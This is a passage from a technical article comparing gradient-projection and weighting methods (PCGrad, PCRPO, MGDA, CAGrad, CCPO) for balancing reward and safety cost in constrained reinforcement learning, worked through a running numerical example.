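In the running example, $g_r=(2,0)$, $g_c=(-1,1)$ and the inner product is $-2$. The projected reward gradient is $(2,0)+(-1,1)=(1,1)$, which is perpendicular to $g_c$ and so leaves cost unchanged to first order. The projected cost-reducing gradient is $(-1,1)+\tfrac12(2,0)=(0,1)$, which leaves reward unchanged. Their average is $(0.5,1)$.

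The copies in step 1 matter. Suppose that the code overwrites $g_r$ with $(1,1)$ and then tests $g_c$ against the new value. The inner product is now zero, so the test finds no conflict and $g_c$ stays at $(-1,1)$. The code runs without error but projects only whichever gradient comes first. *MCPDisCo* (2026), on training language-model agents that use tools, and *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), on humanoid control, both specify that every projection uses the original gradients. (With more than two gradients, the order of the projections also matters.)

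Implementations differ in scale too. Yu and colleagues add the projected gradients, while Liu, Liu and colleagues average them in their version of the pseudocode in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021). With plain gradient steps, averaging the two gradients instead of adding them is equivalent to halving the learning rate.

Scaling the reward and cost advantages separately can change the balance between reward and safety. For example, doubling $g_c$ doubles $g_c^+$ but doesn't change $g_r^+$, which depends on $g_c$ only through its direction, so safety gets more weight in the sum. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* by dividing all the advantages by one common scale, which preserves their relative sizes.

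### Comparison with the plain average

A step of 0.1 times the projected average $(0.5,1)$ raises reward by 0.1 and lowers cost by 0.05. A step of 0.1 times the plain average of the original gradients, $(0.5,0.5)$, also raises reward by 0.1 but leaves cost unchanged, so projection seems to have reduced cost without reducing the reward gain.

The projected vector is longer than the plain average, at 1.12 against 0.71, so a fair comparison needs steps of equal length. With a step length of 0.1, the plain average raises reward by 0.141 and leaves cost unchanged, while the projected vector raises reward by 0.089 and lowers cost by 0.045. Projection therefore lowers cost, but its reward gain is 37% smaller. That is a good trade for a policy over its cost limit, but a poor one if the policy already meets the limit.

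Projection also doesn't reach any direction that a weighted sum could not. Expanding the formulas when the gradients conflict gives

$$g_r^++g_c^+=\left(1+\frac{|g_r\cdot g_c|}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\right)g_r+\left(1+\frac{|g_r\cdot g_c|}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\right)g_c.$$

In the example this is $1.5\,g_r+2\,g_c$, the same direction that a Lagrange multiplier of $\lambda=4/3$ would give. PCGrad adds a rule for choosing the weights at each update from the two gradients alone. The rule gives the shorter gradient the larger weight, so the longer one does not dominate the update. A learned multiplier is instead adjusted according to the constraint residual, which PCGrad does not use.

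### Projecting one gradient or both

An implementer can also project one gradient and leave the other intact, which gives the intact one priority. The table compares the options in the running example, with every step scaled to a length of 0.1:

| Gradient projected | Average | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.141 | 0 |
| Both | (0.5, 1) | +0.089 | −0.045 |
| Reward only | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.100 |
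| Cost only | (1, 0.5) | +0.179 | +0.045 |

Projecting only the reward gradient protects cost. The projected part of the update has no first-order effect on cost, so the cost-reducing gradient has its full effect. The full cost-reducing gradient still opposes reward, however, and reward falls if

$$\lVert g_r\rVert\sin^2\psi<\lVert g_c\rVert\,|\cos\psi|,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the gradients. The example sits exactly on that boundary, which is why its reward doesn't change.

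Projecting only the cost-reducing gradient protects reward in the same way, but here it still raises cost. It removes the part of $g_c$ that would have reduced reward and leaves the part of $g_r$ that increases cost unchanged.

Munn and colleagues chose this second kind of priority for robots that learn from many reward terms. They divide the terms into task rewards, such as tracking a target speed, and regularisers, such as penalties for high torque or for pushing joints to their limits. When the two conflict, the method changes only the regulariser's gradient. Across 13 simulated tasks, it beat ordinary PPO by 4.6% on average, with larger gains on tasks with more conflict (a rank correlation of 0.74). But these regularisers express preferences and set no limit that the policy must meet. If the same rule were applied to a safety cost, it could keep raising the cost after the policy had broken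 the limit. Munn and colleagues trace the idea to classical robot control, where engineers usually give safety the higher priority and restrict lower-priority goals to movements that don't disturb balance or obstacle avoidance.

Projecting both gradients gives neither objective priority. It is the only projection in the table that improves both objectives, and it does so whenever the conflicting gradients are not exactly opposed.

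### The guarantee for a small step

The proof takes two inner products. Let $d=\tfrac12(g_r^++g_c^+)$ be the projected average. By construction $g_r\cdot g_c^+=0$, so only the other half of the update affects reward:

$$g_r\cdot d=\tfrac12\,g_r\cdot g_r^+=\tfrac12\left(\lVert g_r\rVert^2-\frac{(g_r\cdot g_c)^2}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\right)=\tfrac12\lVert g_r\rVert^2\sin^2\psi.$$

Swapping the roles of the gradients gives $g_c\cdot d=\tfrac12\lVert g_c\rVert^2\sin^2\psi$. Both rates are positive unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so a small enough step along $d$ raises reward and lowers cost. In the example, $\sin^2\psi=\tfrac12$, which gives the rates of 1 and 0.5 found above.

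The same formulas show how weak the guarantee becomes as the conflict grows. If a trust region fixes the length of the step, the gains shrink more slowly, but they still shrink to nothing. For two gradients of equal length, the gain in either objective, relative to the gain at a right angle, is:

| Angle | Fixed step size | Fixed step length |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100% | 100% |
| 120° | 75% | 71% |
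| 135° | 50% | 54% |
| 150° | 25% | 37% |
| 170° | 3% | 12% |
| approaching 180° | 0% | 0% |

When the angle between the two gradients is near 180 degrees, almost everything left after the projection may be sampling noise, and a trust region that scales the remainder up to a full-length step will amplify that noise.

These formulas include neither the cost $J_c$ nor the limit $d_{\text{limit}}$. If the limit is 25 and the gradients are exactly opposed, the projected update is zero whether the cost is 10, 25 or 40. As the previous section explained, a zero update is right only when the cost is 25. At 40, CRPO would keep reducing the cost. PCGrad therefore needs a separate rule for when to use it, and in safe learning that rule depends on the constraint residual.

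Liu and colleagues make the equivalent criticism in multi-task learning, where PCGrad can stop at any Pareto-stationary point. They ran it from five starting points on a two-parameter problem, and it finished at different points on the Pareto set, where neither task can improve without worsening the other. Plain gradient descent got stuck before reaching that set in two of the five runs. A CMDP also typically has a range of such points, from cautious policies with little reward to reckless ones with a lot, and usually only those at the cost limit are of interest.

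PCGrad reaches some Pareto-stationary point under fairly mild conditions. Yu and colleagues proved this for two convex losses. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) proves a more general result without assuming convexity. It applies to updates that replace a gradient with the nearest direction that harms no objective, and to averages of such updates. With two gradients, $g_r^+$ is that nearest direction for $g_r$, and $g_c^+$ is the one for $g_c$, so the result covers PCGrad. If the objectives are smooth, the gradients are exact and the step size is suitable, the smallest distance from Pareto stationarity over the first $T$ updates shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$.

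Projection can keep improving an objective that is already satisfied. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) train robots to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas, while using as little energy or other resources as possible. In states where the critics estimate that the chance of success is already high enough, the algorithm projects both gradients whenever they conflict. The required probability was 50%, but on four tasks the trained policies succeeded in 78% to 94% of attempts. The paper attributes such overshooting to the projection, since each update is meant to improve both success and resource use. That explanation fits the mathematics, but the main ablations varied other parts of the algorithm, so it is unclear how much of the surplus came from projection. A large surplus isn't guaranteed either, since a hopping robot barely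 moved and rarely reached its goal when the required probability was set to zero.

### Larger steps and adaptive optimisers

The guarantee concerns slopes, and a real update moves a finite distance. Suppose that the gradient of each objective changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in parameter space. Then a step of size $\eta$ along $d$ certainly raises reward if

$$\eta<\frac{4\lVert g_r\rVert^2}{L\,\lVert g_r-g_c\rVert^2},$$

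and it certainly lowers cost if the same inequality holds with $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ on top. In the running example, the step must be below $0.8/L$ to be sure of lowering cost. With a reward gradient of length 10 and a cost-reducing gradient of length 1 at 120 degrees, it must be below about $0.036/L$. So when reward dominates, a step that suits reward may be far too long to guarantee any reduction in cost. *MCPDisCo* includes a similar warning, that projection doesn't guarantee steady improvement with finite steps, regularisation or noisy gradients.

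The choice of optimiser can also undo the guarantee. Yu and colleagues recommend passing the projected gradient to any standard optimiser, including Adam. But a vector perpendicular to a gradient may not stay perpendicular after Adam rescales each component. If Adam multiplies the first parameter's step by 3 and leaves the second's unchanged, the projected average $(0.5,1)$ becomes $(1.5,1)$, which raises cost by 0.5 per unit step instead of lowering it. Adam's momentum is a further complication because part of each step comes from earlier gradients.

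The remedy is to project with the optimiser's own inner product, using the matrix $P$ from the previous section. The projected reward gradient is then

$$g_r^+=g_r-\frac{g_r^\top P\,g_c}{g_c^\top P\,g_c}\,g_c,$$

and similarly for cost. With the rescaling above, the projected average becomes $(0.25,1.25)$ and the actual step direction $(0.75,1.25)$, which improves both objectives again. Gu and colleagues apply their projection to gradients already multiplied by the inverse Fisher matrix, but they write it with the ordinary dot product, and in that form the first-order guarantee can fail.

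### When PCGrad beats the plain sum

Yu and colleagues note that conflict alone doesn't make projection worthwhile, because averaging the gradients should normally be the right way to reduce the average loss. They attribute poor multi-task training to the combination of conflicting gradients, a large difference in their lengths, and high curvature. High curvature means the slopes change quickly, so a long step helps the dominant task less and harms the other more than expected from the gradients.

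Their second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves the combined loss no higher than one plain step of the same size $t$. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the task gradients, $L$ for the largest curvature of the combined loss and $\ell$ for a lower bound on its average curvature along the plain step. The conditions are

$$\cos\psi\le-\frac{2\lVert g_1\rVert\lVert g_2\rVert}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2+\lVert g_2\rVert^2},\qquad \ell\ge\xi L,\qquad t\ge\frac{2}{\ell-\xi L},$$

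where

$$\xi=\sin^2\psi\,\frac{\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert^2}{\lVert g_1+g_2\rVert^2}.$$

The condition on the cosine requires both strong conflict and unequal lengths. If the gradients are equally long, it holds only when they point in exactly opposite directions. In the running example, the gradients are 135 degrees apart, so one must be at least 2.4 times as long as the other. The actual ratio is 1.4, so the theorem doesn't apply.

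The theorem's condition on the step size implies $t\ge2/\ell$. A plain step of that size overshoots so far that it doesn't reduce the combined loss, but a smaller learning rate would fix that too. Yu and colleagues' convergence theorem requires $t\le1/L$, so no single step size satisfies both theorems. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and PCGrad can help without them. However, the theorems don't establish that projection beats a plain sum with a well-chosen learning rate.

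The original experiments were more encouraging. Yu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on sets of 10 and 50 manipulation tasks, using soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience. With PCGrad, one policy learned all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of those in the larger one. Without it, a shared policy failed to learn half the tasks in either set. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later, PCGrad's success rates were lower, at 72% on the smaller set and 50% on the larger, but still well above the 49% and 36% of a plain shared policy. In an ablation, Yu and colleagues found that changing only the direction of the update helped much more than changing only its length, though changing both worked best.

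The robot had to do well on each of those tasks, and improving on any of them was always useful. In a CMDP, lowering the safety cost further is pointless once it is within its limit, so the multi-task results provide little evidence about how projection affects reward near that limit.

### PCRPO's argument from vector length

Gu and colleagues call their method projection constraint-rectified policy optimization (PCRPO). They argue that when the gradients conflict, averaging the projected gradients is better than averaging the originals because the projected average is at least as long as the original one. They take this to mean that projection prevents the gradients from cancelling each other.

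The claim about length is true for some pairs of gradients and false for others. The squared lengths of the two sums are

$$\lVert g_r+g_c\rVert^2=\lVert g_r\rVert^2+\lVert g_c\rVert^2+2g_r\cdot g_c,\qquad \lVert g_r^++g_c^+\rVert^2=\sin^2\psi\,\lVert g_r-g_c\rVert^2.$$

If the gradients have equal lengths, the squared length of the projected sum is $(1-\cos\psi)^2$ times that of the plain sum, a factor that is never below 1 when they conflict. At 120 degrees, the projected sum is 1.5 times as long. But if the lengths are 10 and 1 at the same angle, the plain sum has a squared length of 91 and the projected sum only 83.25. At this angle, the claim fails whenever one gradient is more than about 6.9 times as long as the other. Ratios that large do occur. The balancing robot in the previous section had an average ratio of 36 when it leaned least.

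Projection increases the weight on both $g_r$ and $g_c$, and the paper wrongly concludes in its proof that the sum must be at least as long as before. Because the two gradients point partly against each other, adding more of both can make the sum shorter. With lengths 10 and 1, projection turns $g_r+g_c$ into $1.05\,g_r+6\,g_c$, so almost all the extra weight goes to the shorter gradient, which points partly against the longer one.

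Length is also the wrong measure of success. In this example, a small step along the plain sum raises reward at a rate of 95 and cost at a rate of 4. The projected sum is shorter, but a step along it raises reward at a rate of 75 and lowers cost at a rate of 0.75, which is what a safety researcher would want. The argument also conflicts with PCGrad's theory. In Yu and colleagues' theorem, $\xi$ is the squared length of the projected sum divided by that of the plain sum. Since $\ell$ cannot exceed $L$, their curvature condition requires $\xi\le1$, so the theorem applies only when projection does not lengthen the update.

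PCRPO limits each update by KL divergence. An optimiser that scales every step to the edge of a trust region uses only the direction of the gradient vector, so the vector's length does not affect the update.

### PCRPO's account of PCGrad

The PCRPO paper describes PCGrad as projecting only one gradient, with the update $\tfrac12(g_r+g_c^+)$, and objects that this update can still conflict with $g_c$. The objection is correct for that update. In the running example, the update is $(1,0.5)$, which is 108 degrees from $g_c$ and raises cost.

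But that isn't PCGrad. Yu and colleagues project each task's gradient against the other's, and their appendix writes the two-task update as

$$g_1+g_2-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2,$$

which subtracts a component from both. The pseudocode in Liu and colleagues' appendix likewise loops over every task. The one-sided update is what results from the overwriting mistake described earlier, when the code processes the cost-reducing gradient first.

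With equal weights, PCRPO's update for conflicting gradients is therefore half of PCGrad's, and the same is true when the gradients don't conflict. PCRPO adds the option of other weights and the slack rules that decide when to blend. The misreading also affects one of PCRPO's ablations, which the paper presents as a comparison with PCGrad's algorithm. If the code follows the paper's equation, the comparison is actually with one-sided projection.

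### What PCRPO's theorem proves

PCRPO comes with a theorem that the paper describes as guaranteeing monotonic improvement and convergence to optimal performance. The proof tracks a single function $f$ whose gradient is $g_r+g_c$. Since $g_c$ is minus the gradient of cost, that function is $f=J_r-J_c$, up to a constant. For conflicting gradients and a step size $\eta$ no larger than $1/L$, where $L$ now bounds the curvature of $f$, the lower bound simplifies to

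$$f(\theta_{t+1})-f(\theta_t)\ge\frac{\eta\sin^2\psi}{8}\left(3\lVert g_r\rVert^2+3\lVert g_c\rVert^2+2g_r\cdot g_c\right).$$

The right-hand side is positive unless the gradients are exactly opposed, so with exact gradients each such step increases reward minus cost.

This doesn't guarantee that reward rises or that cost falls. If reward rises by 2 and cost rises by 1, $f$ increases but the policy becomes less safe. The first-order guarantee above covers each objective, but only for steps small enough to satisfy both earlier inequalities, which can be much stricter than $\eta\le1/L$.

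A theorem about $f$ cannot show that projection is better than the plain sum, because the plain sum is the gradient of $f$ and so increases it fastest. In the running example, a very short step along the plain sum increases $f$ about 5% more than a step of the same length along the projected sum.

The claim of convergence to the optimum has a further gap, because $f$ can rise at every step and still level off below its maximum. It may also have many local maxima when the policy is a neural network. Even the global maximum of $f$ would not generally solve the CMDP, because maximising $J_r-J_c$ fixes the Lagrange multiplier at 1, whatever the cost limit. If the right multiplier for a limit of 25 is 2, this objective puts too little weight on cost, and its best policy can exceed the limit.

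## Choosing the weights of a blended update

Projection is one way to decide how much each gradient counts in an update, and other methods choose the weights directly. With two gradients, all these methods produce a weighted sum of $g_r$ and $g_c$, so one number is enough to compare the directions of their updates.

### Projection as an implied multiplier

The previous section showed that PCGrad's update in the running example has the same direction as one with a Lagrange multiplier of 4/3. Any weighted sum $w_rg_r+w_cg_c$ has an implied multiplier of this kind, $\lambda=w_c/w_r$. Write $q=-g_r\cdot g_c$ for the amount by which the gradients oppose each other, which is 2 in the example. Two-sided and one-sided projection then compare as follows:

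| Gradient projected | Weighted sum | Running example | Implied $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $\left(1+\frac{q}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\right)g_r+\left(1+\frac{q}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\right)g_c$ | $1.5\,g_r+2\,g_c$ | 1.33 |
| Reward only | $g_r+\left(1+\frac{q}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\right)g_c$ | $g_r+2\,g_c$ | 2 |
| Cost only | $\left(1+\frac{q}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\right)g_r+g_c$ | $1.5\,g_r+g_c$ | 0.67 |

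*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves in general that PCGrad is equivalent to rescaling each task's loss at every step. In *On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write PCGrad in this form, along with MGDA and CAGrad, which are described below. An implementer who has both gradients needs only $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$, $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ and $g_r\cdot g_c$ to compute the weights for any of these three methods.

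### The range of weights that improves both objectives

Take the blend $v=wg_r+(1-w)g_c$, where $w$ is the share of weight on reward and the gradients conflict. A small step along $v$ raises reward if $w\lVert g_r\rVert^2>(1-w)q$, and lowers cost if $(1-w)\lVert g_c\rVert^2>wq$. Solving both for $w$ gives the range that Hao and colleagues derive:

$$\frac{q}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2+q}<w<\frac{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2+q}.$$

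In the running example, $w$ must lie between $2/6 \approx 0.333$ and $2/4 = 0.5$. Below 0.333 the step lowers reward, and above 0.5 it raises cost. The plain average left cost unchanged because it has $w=0.5$.

It is easier to see why the range moves if we write it in terms of $\lambda$. Let $\rho=\lVert g_r\rVert/\lVert g_c\rVert$ be the norm ratio and $\psi$ the angle between the gradients. Then

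$$\rho\,|\cos\psi|<\lambda<\frac{\rho}{|\cos\psi|}.$$

The norm ratio determines the middle of the range of multipliers that improve both objectives, and the angle between the gradients determines its width. The upper end of the range is four times the lower end at 120 degrees, twice the lower end at 135 degrees, and only 3% higher at 170 degrees. When the gradients are exactly opposed, no multiplier improves both objectives.

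Both quantities change during training. The balancing robot in the section on measurement had an average norm ratio of about 36 when it leaned least and about 1.2 otherwise. If the norm ratio of two gradients at 135 degrees changed in the same way, the range would move from 26–51 to 0.85–1.7, so no fixed multiplier would fall in both ranges.

Weights on the projected gradients don't have this problem. Suppose the update is $\alpha g_r^++\beta g_c^+$ with any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$. As $\beta/\alpha$ grows from zero to infinity, the implied $\lambda$ moves from the lower end of the range to the upper end. In the running example, even the lopsided weights 0.9 and 0.1 imply $\lambda=1.05$, still above the minimum of 1. Projection makes no new directions available, but the best argument for projecting before weighting is that any positive weights then keep $\lambda$ within the range, even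 as the range moves. Gu and colleagues leave the weights in PCRPO free but analyse only the case in which both are 0.5.

### MGDA and equal gains

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, chooses the shortest vector among all the averages of the gradients:

$$v=wg_r+(1-w)g_c,\qquad w=\left[\frac{(g_c-g_r)\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_r-g_c\rVert^2}\right]_{[0,1]},$$

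where the brackets mean that values outside the interval from 0 to 1 move to its nearer end. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, give this formula for two tasks and adapted the algorithm to large neural networks.

The shortest vector is useful because it points in the direction that maximises the smaller of the two gains for a given step length. If a step along $v$ helped reward more than cost, shifting some weight to the cost-reducing gradient would shorten $v$, so $v$ would not have been the shortest. Unless the formula has to clip $w$, both gains therefore equal $\lVert v\rVert^2$. In the running example, $w=4/10$ and

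$$v=0.4\,(2,0)+0.6\,(-1,1)=(0.2,0.6).$$

A small step along $v$ raises reward and lowers cost at the same rate of 0.4. The implied multiplier is 1.5. If $v$ is zero, the policy is at a Pareto-stationary point and MGDA stops.

MGDA can change the update even when the gradients do not conflict. If $g_r=(2,0)$ and $g_c=(0.5,0.1)$, their inner product is positive and PCGrad leaves both unchanged. MGDA sets $w=0$ and follows only $g_c$, because that is the shortest weighted average of the two.

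### CAGrad and the worst gain near the average

Liu and colleagues designed CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) to help the worse-off objective without losing sight of the average one. Let $g_0=\tfrac12(g_r+g_c)$. CAGrad solves

$$\max_v\ \min(g_r\cdot v,\ g_c\cdot v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert v-g_0\rVert\le\kappa\lVert g_0\rVert,$$

where the constant $\kappa$ (the paper's $c$) sets how far the update may move from the average. There is no need to search over millions of parameters. With $g_w=wg_r+(1-w)g_c$, the algorithm finds the $w$ between 0 and 1 that minimises

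$$g_w\cdot g_0+\kappa\lVert g_0\rVert\lVert g_w\rVert,$$

and then takes $v=g_0+\kappa\lVert g_0\rVert\,g_w/\lVert g_w\rVert$.

In the running example, $g_0=(0.5,0.5)$ raises reward at a rate of 1 and leaves cost unchanged, so cost gains less than reward. With $\kappa=0.25$, the minimum is at $w=0$, and CAGrad adds a short vector along $g_c$ to get $(0.375,0.625)$, which gives gains of 0.75 for reward and 0.25 for cost. With $\kappa=0.5$, the update is $(0.25,0.75)$ and both gains are 0.5. This update points in the same direction as MGDA's, and a larger $\kappa$ would lengthen it without changing its direction.

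CAGrad differs from MGDA in where it stops. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average objective if $\kappa<1$ and the step size is small enough. With the exactly opposed gradients $(2,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, MGDA stops, but CAGrad with $\kappa=0.5$ moves along $(0.25,0)$, which raises both reward and cost.

For a CMDP, however, the average objective is $(J_r-J_c)/2$, which ignores the cost limit, as the previous section explained for PCRPO. Liu and colleagues mention that $g_0$ could be the gradient of another objective, and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) does this by replacing the average with user-specified weights. In safe learning, the natural choice would be the gradient of $J_r-\lambda J_c$ with a learned $\lambda$, which would account for the cost limit.

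### CCPO and inverse-norm weights

Hao and colleagues call their method cone-constrained policy optimization (CCPO). The cone is the set of all positive combinations of $g_r^+$ and $g_c^+$. Within it, CCPO weights each projected gradient inversely to the length of the original:

$$v=\frac{\lVert g_c\rVert}{\lVert g_r\rVert+\lVert g_c\rVert}\,g_r^++\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_r\rVert+\lVert g_c\rVert}\,g_c^+.$$

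The purpose is to stop the longer gradient from dominating. Projection shortens both gradients by the same factor, $\sin\psi$, so after weighting the two parts of the update are equally long. In the running example the weights are 0.414 and 0.586, and

$$v=0.414\,(1,1)+0.586\,(0,1)\approx(0.41,1.0).$$

Substituting the projection formulas shows that this direction is simpler than it looks:

$$v=\frac{1+|\cos\psi|}{\lVert g_r\rVert+\lVert g_c\rVert}\left(\lVert g_c\rVert\,g_r+\lVert g_r\rVert\,g_c\right).$$

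The vector in brackets is proportional to $g_r/\lVert g_r\rVert+g_c/\lVert g_c\rVert$, so CCPO's update bisects the angle between the original gradients. Dividing each gradient by its length and adding the results would give the same direction without any projection. The implied multiplier is the ratio of the gradients' norms (1.41 here), which is always inside the range that improves both objectives.

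The rules can now be compared at a common step length of 0.1:

| Rule | Weight on reward, $w$ | Implied $\lambda$ | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 1 | +0.141 | 0 |
| CAGrad, $\kappa=0.25$ | 0.44 | 1.25 | +0.103 | −0.034 |
| PCGrad | 0.43 | 1.33 | +0.089 | −0.045 |
| CCPO | 0.41 | 1.41 | +0.077 | −0.054 |
| MGDA | 0.40 | 1.5 | +0.063 | −0.063 |

The differences are modest because the gradients are of similar length. They become large when one gradient is much longer than the other.

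### CCPO's guarantee for a finite step

CCPO's main theorem is about a single update. Suppose that the reward gradient changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of distance in parameter space and the risk gradient by at most $L_c$, and that the whole update stays in a bounded region where this holds. Suppose also that both gradients are exact and nonzero, and that they conflict without being exactly opposed. Then any step size

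$$0<\eta<\min\left(\frac1{2L_r},\frac1{2L_c}\right)$$

raises the return and lowers the risk.

The proof compares the first-order gain with the most that curvature can take away. Reward rises by at least $\eta\,g_r\cdot v-\tfrac12L_r\eta^2\lVert v\rVert^2$, which is positive if $\eta<2\,g_r\cdot v/(L_r\lVert v\rVert^2)$. With CCPO's weights,

$$g_r\cdot v=\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert^2\lVert g_c\rVert\sin^2\psi}{\lVert g_r\rVert+\lVert g_c\rVert},\qquad\lVert v\rVert\le\frac{2\lVert g_r\rVert\lVert g_c\rVert\sin\psi}{\lVert g_r\rVert+\lVert g_c\rVert}.$$

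The factors of $\sin^2\psi$ cancel, and the limit on $\eta$ is at least

$$\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert+\lVert g_c\rVert}{2L_r\lVert g_c\rVert}>\frac1{2L_r}.$$

The same argument works for risk, so a single step size is enough for every angle and norm ratio, which improves on PCGrad. With a reward gradient of length 10, a cost-reducing gradient of length 1 and an angle of 120 degrees between them, PCGrad's averaged update needs a step size below about $0.036/L$ to guarantee a lower cost, whereas CCPO's can be up to $0.5/L$.

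Part of that difference comes from CCPO's shorter update, which is at most twice as long as the shorter gradient and shrinks to zero as the angle approaches 180 degrees. In the same example, the CCPO vector has length 1.36 and PCGrad's has length 4.56, so CCPO can safely move about four times as far as PCGrad, rather than fourteen times. The theorem depends on this shrinkage, which is lost if the optimiser rescales every update to a fixed length, as a trust-region method may do.

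CCPO has rules for the cases that the theorem doesn't cover. If $\sin\psi$ falls below a small threshold, the gradients are nearly opposed, and the algorithm follows the risk-reducing gradient alone. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, this happens when $\psi$ exceeds about 174 degrees. If one gradient is nearly zero, the algorithm follows the other, and if both are, it skips the update. When the gradients don't conflict, it adds them with a fixed weight on risk.

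The fallback makes sense for CCPO's own problem, which has no positive cost limit. Its risk measure lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only for a policy that never violates a constraint, so less risk is always better. With a cost limit of 25, the fallback would be a mistake, because the best policy at the limit should have nearly opposed gradients. The fallback would give up reward to push that policy's cost below a limit it already meets.

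A further theorem, which covers all of training, assumes that the risk gradient is never small while risk is well above its minimum. This rules out getting stuck at a risky policy. Hao and colleagues point to a result of this kind for policies stored as tables, but a neural network may not satisfy the assumption. If it holds and the gradients are exact, CCPO comes within any chosen tolerance of the lowest possible risk and stays there, and at some later update little first-order improvement in return remains. This takes a finite number of updates, but the bound on that number is loose. Once the tolerances are small, halving the risk tolerance multiplies the bound on the time to reach the low-risk region by at least 16.

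The theorems assume exact gradients. In practice, CCPO drops a weighting factor from the risk gradient and may use PPO's clipped objectives, and the theorems cover neither change.

### Sensitivity to reward and cost scaling

Suppose that a developer records a cost of 10 instead of 1 for each step above the speed threshold, and raises the limit from 25 to 250. The problem is unchanged, but $g_c$ is now ten times as long. The table shows the implied multiplier for the running example, converted back to the original units, in which the range that improves both objectives is 1 to 2:

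| Rule | Costs × 0.1 | Original costs | Costs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| PCGrad | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| MGDA | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| CAGrad, $\kappa=0.5$ | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.38 |
| CCPO | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

PCGrad stays within the range, but scaling up the costs moves it towards safety. MGDA moves the other way, so a developer who multiplies the costs by 10 to make the robot more careful would make it less careful. CAGrad leaves the range in the first column, where it raises cost, and in the last, where it lowers reward, because the region around the average no longer contains a direction that improves both objectives.

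*MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) describes the same weakness in MGDA, which often gives too much priority to objectives with small gradients. One remedy is to divide each gradient by its length first, which gives CCPO's direction when there are two gradients. The paper argues that this discards magnitude, so an objective that has already converged counts as much as one that hasn't. This matters in safe learning because once a policy rarely incurs cost, its cost gradient may be short and mostly noise, yet inverse-norm weights give it the same influence as a long, reliable reward gradient. CCPO's cutoff for nearly zero gradients helps only if the developer sets it above the noise level.

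CCPO's immunity to scaling also ends when the gradients stop conflicting, since the fixed weight on risk then applies to the raw gradients.

The optimiser can undo the chosen blend, as the previous section showed for Adam. In *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026) propose a three-line repair for ConFIG. ConFIG chooses an update that makes equal angles with all the gradients, so with two gradients it bisects the angle between them. The repair sets to zero every component of Adam's step whose sign disagrees with the blend, then enlarges the rest to compensate. On three physics problems with neural networks, it reduced the error by 19% to 28% compared with ordinary Adam and ConFIG.

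This repair helps when Adam's momentum points the wrong way, but it can miss errors from Adam's rescaling. If Adam triples the first component of CCPO's update in the running example, $(0.41,1.0)$ becomes $(1.24,1.0)$, which raises cost. Both components keep their signs, so the repair would not change the direction.

### Bias from weights computed on noisy gradients

Averaging two noisy gradients with fixed weights gives the right update on average, because the errors cancel over many batches. If the weights depend on the same noisy gradients, the update is biased, because a batch that produces an unusually long or short gradient also changes that gradient's weight, and the errors no longer cancel. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) identified this bias in MGDA.

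Rare costs show how large the effect can be. Suppose that half the batches in the running example contain no costly steps and give $\hat g_c=(0,0)$, while the other half give $(-2,2)$. The average is still the true gradient, $(-1,1)$. Keep the reward gradient exact and apply each rule to every batch:

| Rule | Update from exact gradients | Average update from noisy gradients | Cost per unit step, exact | Cost per unit step, noisy |
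|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) | −0.5 | 0 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| CCPO | (0.41, 1.0) | (1.29, 0.71) | −0.59 | +0.59 |

PCGrad no longer reduces cost at all. On batches without costs, the gradients don't conflict, so it follows the reward gradient, and its updates on the other batches don't make up the difference. MGDA makes no update on batches without costs, because the shortest blend of the two gradients is zero. CCPO's rule does worst because it follows the full reward gradient whenever the cost gradient is zero. In CCPO itself, the risk gradient comes from a learned estimate of future violations and would seldom be exactly zero, so the last row shows a problem with using these weights on raw recorded costs.

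Zhou and colleagues prove that noise can do worse than cancel the benefit. They construct a convex problem with two losses to minimise:

$$f_1=(x+3)^2+y^2+8,\qquad f_2=(x-3)^2+y^2+8,$$

with $x$ between −1 and 1 and $y\ge0$. Every Pareto-optimal point has $y=0$, so a good update should always reduce $y$. For each loss separately, the algorithm samples one of two versions with equal probability. One has its minimum at $y=2$ and the other at $y=-2$, and their average is the true loss.

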